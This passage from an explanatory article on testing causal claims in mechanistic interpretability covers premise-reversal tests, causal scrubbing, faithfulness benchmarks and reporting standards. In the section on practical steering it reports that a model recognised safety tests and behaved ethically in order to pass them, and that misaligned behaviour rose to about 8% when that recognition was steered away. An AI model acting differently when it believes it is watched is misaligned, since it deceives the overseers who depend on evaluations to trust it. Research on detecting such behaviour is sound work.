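For a claim about reasoning (claim 5), the evidence should show that the model's answers follow changes in the premises. Suppose a problem says that every box in a warehouse is sealed and asks whether "box 7 is sealed" is true or false. If the premise is changed to say that no box is sealed, a model that applies it should switch from "true" to "false". An edit that improves inference should make correct switches more common. Changing an irrelevant premise is a useful control because the answer should stay the same.

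### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher boosts attention to the premises of logic problems by adding a bias to the premises' attention scores in 40 heads, at every later position in the prompt. The researcher claims that the model now uses the premises when it produces an answer, so the connections named in the explanation run from the last position in the prompt to the premises. The 1,000 problems are all true-or-false questions, and none were used to choose the heads.

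| Claim | Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output changes | Accuracy on new problems | 60% → 70% | Supported |
| 2. The edited attention is responsible | Same edit in 20 matched head sets | 58% to 66% | The choice of heads matters |
| 3. The named pathway is responsible | Restore the original weights on the named connections | 67% | About 30% of the gain depends on them |
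| 4. The unedited model uses the pathway | Not run | None | Unknown |
| 5. The reasoning changes | Reverse a premise | Answer follows it in 50% of cases without the edit, 52% with it | Little sign of changed inference |

None of the twenty control sets reached 70%, which gives $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$. A single control set at 70% would have doubled the p-value. Some of the gain may not be specific to the selected heads. If the control sets averaged 62%, then boosting the premises in any 40 heads from those layers would typically add 2 points, leaving 8 points due to the selection. The researcher also hasn't measured where the added attention came from, so some of the gain could come from reduced attention to other tokens.

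Restoring the named connections removes 3 of the 10 points gained, so the explanation doesn't account for most of the gain. The other 7 might come from earlier positions, such as the words of the question, which also attend more to the premises under the edit and can pass that information on.

The 3 points should be compared with the gain from the edit. Barez and colleagues' necessity score instead compares performance after a removal with total performance, which is sensible for measuring how much a head contributes to a whole task. Here it would give $1 - 67/70$, or 4%, because most of the 70% was there before the edit.

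Editing only the named connections would help interpret the 30%. If accuracy rose to 63%, the two tests would agree. If it rose to 69%, those connections could produce nearly all of the gain on their own, and something else must have compensated for them in the restoring test.

For the reversal test, the researcher writes a second version of each problem, reversing one premise so that the correct answer switches between "true" and "false". If the model answers both versions correctly, its answer follows the premise. Accuracy on the original problems can then be split into the share of problems the model gets right in both versions and the share it gets right only in the original.

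| | Right on both versions | Right on the original only | Accuracy on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| With the edit | 52% | 18% | 70% |

A model that gets only the original right has given the same answer to both versions, so 8 of the 10 points come from additional cases in which the reversal didn't change its answer. A general shift towards "true" could produce this pattern if "true" was usually the right answer to the original problems. The remaining 2 points might reflect better inference but could easily be due to chance. If the edit gained 85 pairs and lost 65, for example, the difference would not be statistically significant.

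The researcher can reasonably report a gain that depends on the choice of heads, and that about 30% of the gain depends on the named connections. Claiming that the edit makes the model reason better from its premises would go well beyond these results.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test of a pathway. Researchers at this AI safety organisation wanted to test a complete explanation at once, including its claims about what doesn't matter. The method works as follows:

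1. Write the explanation as a diagram of steps, and match each step to a part of the model.
2. For each of these parts, find other inputs on which the explanation says that the step has the same result. Replace the part's activation with its activation on one of them, chosen at random.
3. Replace the activations of parts that the explanation leaves out with those from any other input.
4. Make all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

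Suppose an explanation says that one part of a model checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. To test this, researchers can run the model on an input that starts with 5 and replace that part's activation with the one from an input that starts with 8. If the model relies on the exact number instead, its performance will probably fall.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial versions of their explanation preserved 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and the full version preserved 72%. A standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model preserved only 35%, which rose to 86% after they allowed information to flow along several more routes.

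The low first score is a good argument for the method, because induction heads were among the best-understood parts of language models. But it is hard to say what score is good enough. One of the method's authors later wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The test can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If the decisive premise always came first in the invented example, the test couldn't show whether a head finds the decisive premise or just the first one. An incomplete explanation can also score too highly if it leaves out parts of the model that normally lower its performance.

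Combining scrubbing with activation patching helps. According to *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, part of the documentation for a suite of interpretability tests, if patching shows that some components matter but the explanation fails scrubbing, the explanation is probably wrong about how they matter.

### Benchmarks and their scores

Benchmarks test the methods that researchers use to find pathways. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced one with four tasks and five models. One track compares ways of finding the components and connections that matter for a task, and the other compares ways of finding where a model represents a particular variable. In a competition based on this benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the organisers scored the second track by changing the supposed variable inside the model and measuring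 whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. This is close to the premise-reversal test, except that the change happens inside the model instead of in the prompt.

For the first track, the organisers measured the faithfulness of circuits, which are sets of components and connections in the model. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it preserves the model's behaviour when a researcher replaces the signals from everything else. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of score can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. They compared circuits from four automated search methods on four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit ranked higher matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

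Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to the replacement signals, which change the inputs to the remaining components. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the preference reversed in 96, which is good evidence that the changed inputs contribute to the problem. The rates are harder to interpret because the faithfulness score compares whole probability distributions while the measure of behaviour counts matching answers, so the two would sometimes disagree anyway. The measure of behaviour also relies on replaced signals.

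The same problem affects pathway tests for attention edits. Editing only the named connections tests them in an otherwise unchanged model, while the full edit changes much more. A researcher should therefore report both shares, not just the more impressive one.

### Proposals for reporting and inference

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, what strategy supports it and which assumptions it needs. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. In the invented example, one assumption is that the boost didn't work by drawing attention away from something distracting. Measuring the displaced attention would test this assumption.

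Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but this evidence is limited because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and also found no such section, though six of the papers discussed some assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half were worded in a way that readers could take as stronger than the method supports. For example, calling a set of heads "the circuit" for a task implies that no other set could perform it. They attribute this mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

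*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu and colleagues, is the proposal closest to the five claims. It distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. An ablation can show that a head matters, but the result may fit several accounts of what the head does. To choose between them, a researcher has to predict where and when the effect should appear and what should stay the same. Checking these predictions against the individual steps of a proof tests reasoning better than checking the final answer. For example, if boosted attention helps a model apply a premise in the third step, reversing that premise should change the third step and those that depend on it, but not the first two.

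Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training even as the components that implement it change. If many other sets of heads had matched the selected set in the invented example, the explanation in terms of particular heads would have failed, but the model might still have had a process for consulting premises that was spread across many heads.

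Hu and colleagues expect researchers to return to these questions as evidence accumulates, and don't intend them as a checklist. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues similarly warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want shared guidelines that researchers can revise, partly because two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

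These are sensible reasons not to use the five claims as a pass/fail test. But a general standard probably won't require researchers to check which tokens lost attention through the softmax, and whether their explanation of an attention edit is right can depend on that. Researchers need some requirements specific to the intervention as well as general principles.

### When a better output is enough

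Many people who steer models don't need an explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete account of how models work. The team now judges research by measurable progress on tasks that stand in for a practical goal. They regret spending much of 2024 on a method for breaking activations into features, because they were improving its scores on technical measures that were poor guides to whether the features were useful.

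Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector linked to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The intervention was useful even though nobody could fully explain the model.

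For practical steering, evidence for claim 1 is enough if the developer can measure the desired output directly, on inputs like those expected in use, and has checked for damage to other abilities. It also helps if users can easily notice and correct a failure. Steering a model to describe the left half of a picture, as in the earlier example, usually meets these conditions, so it doesn't matter much whether the heads took attention from the right half or from the prompt.

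Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it will carry over to the real goal, and that whether it does depends on why the method worked. This objection is strong when conditions are likely to change. In the invented example, a developer could use the edit to gain 10 points on similar problems, but the same edit might lower accuracy on problems where "false" was usually the right answer, and the original accuracy test would not detect this.

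The Sonnet example also needs more than claim 1, because it depends on a claim about how the intervention works. An observed rate of 8% describes how the model would behave outside a test only if the steering removed the model's recognition of the test without itself causing the bad behaviour. Steering with other vectors of the same size would be a relevant control.

### Cost

Control sets account for most of the runs. The invented example would need about 30 runs per problem: one without the edit, five at different strengths, twenty for control sets, two for the pathway tests and two for the reversed version. Running the control sets at all five strengths would raise the total to 110. That many runs is practical for short answers from a small model but takes a lot of compute when each answer follows thousands of words of reasoning.

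When testing ablations, Huang measured the effect of each head alone, then averaged those effects in 1,000 random combinations without running the model again. The entire GPT-2 experiment took under four minutes on an ordinary processor. This shortcut doesn't work for an edit to 40 heads at once, because their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Causal scrubbing can require much more computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the explanation. Testing also takes human work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, notes that existing methods come in separate programs with incompatible formats. It identifies constructing suitable prompt pairs as the main practical obstacle for people with their own data. The premise-reversal test has the same difficulty, because someone has to check that each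 reversal changes the correct answer.

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. If editing several control sets of heads has the same effect as editing the selected ones, there is little reason to trace a pathway through the selected heads in particular.

### Missed effects

A demanding standard will reject some true claims. Self-repair makes this likely in pathway tests, because other heads may compensate when a researcher restores or blocks the named connections. In the invented example, those connections could truly contribute more than 30%. To check, the researcher could restore them again while keeping later attention patterns fixed at their values under the full edit. If accuracy then fell to 62% instead of 67%, changes in later attention had probably hidden most of the contribution. Fixing those patterns can also disturb the model, so this test would need its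 own control.

A negative result is more useful when it comes with a limit on the effect the test could have missed. Quirke tried to switch an operation inside a longer calculation, such as the addition in $(a+b) \times c$, by adding a direction to the residual stream. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials. The 95% confidence interval reached 10.9%, well below the 30% Quirke had chosen in advance as an effect worth detecting. This rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer, but the model may store the operation somewhere else or in a form that one direction can't capture. As in the transfer tests, Quirke had no positive control that matched this setting.

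### Models with closed internals

People who can use a model only through its public interface can reverse premises in the prompt and see whether the answers change accordingly, which is useful evidence about behaviour. But they can't edit or record the model's attention, so they can't test whether an attention edit changes that behaviour or which heads are responsible.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, two models could give the same answers to every prompt an outsider tries but compute those answers differently, and only an intervention might tell them apart.

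Outsiders can run the tests on a model with public weights, but the results may not apply to a closed model. Even among open models, editing similar heads has had widely varying effects. The company that runs the closed model could run the tests itself and publish the results for every control set, including any that worked as well as the selected heads. It could also let independent auditors choose the problems and the control sets. Without independent access, claims 2 to 4 about a closed model depend on the company's account.
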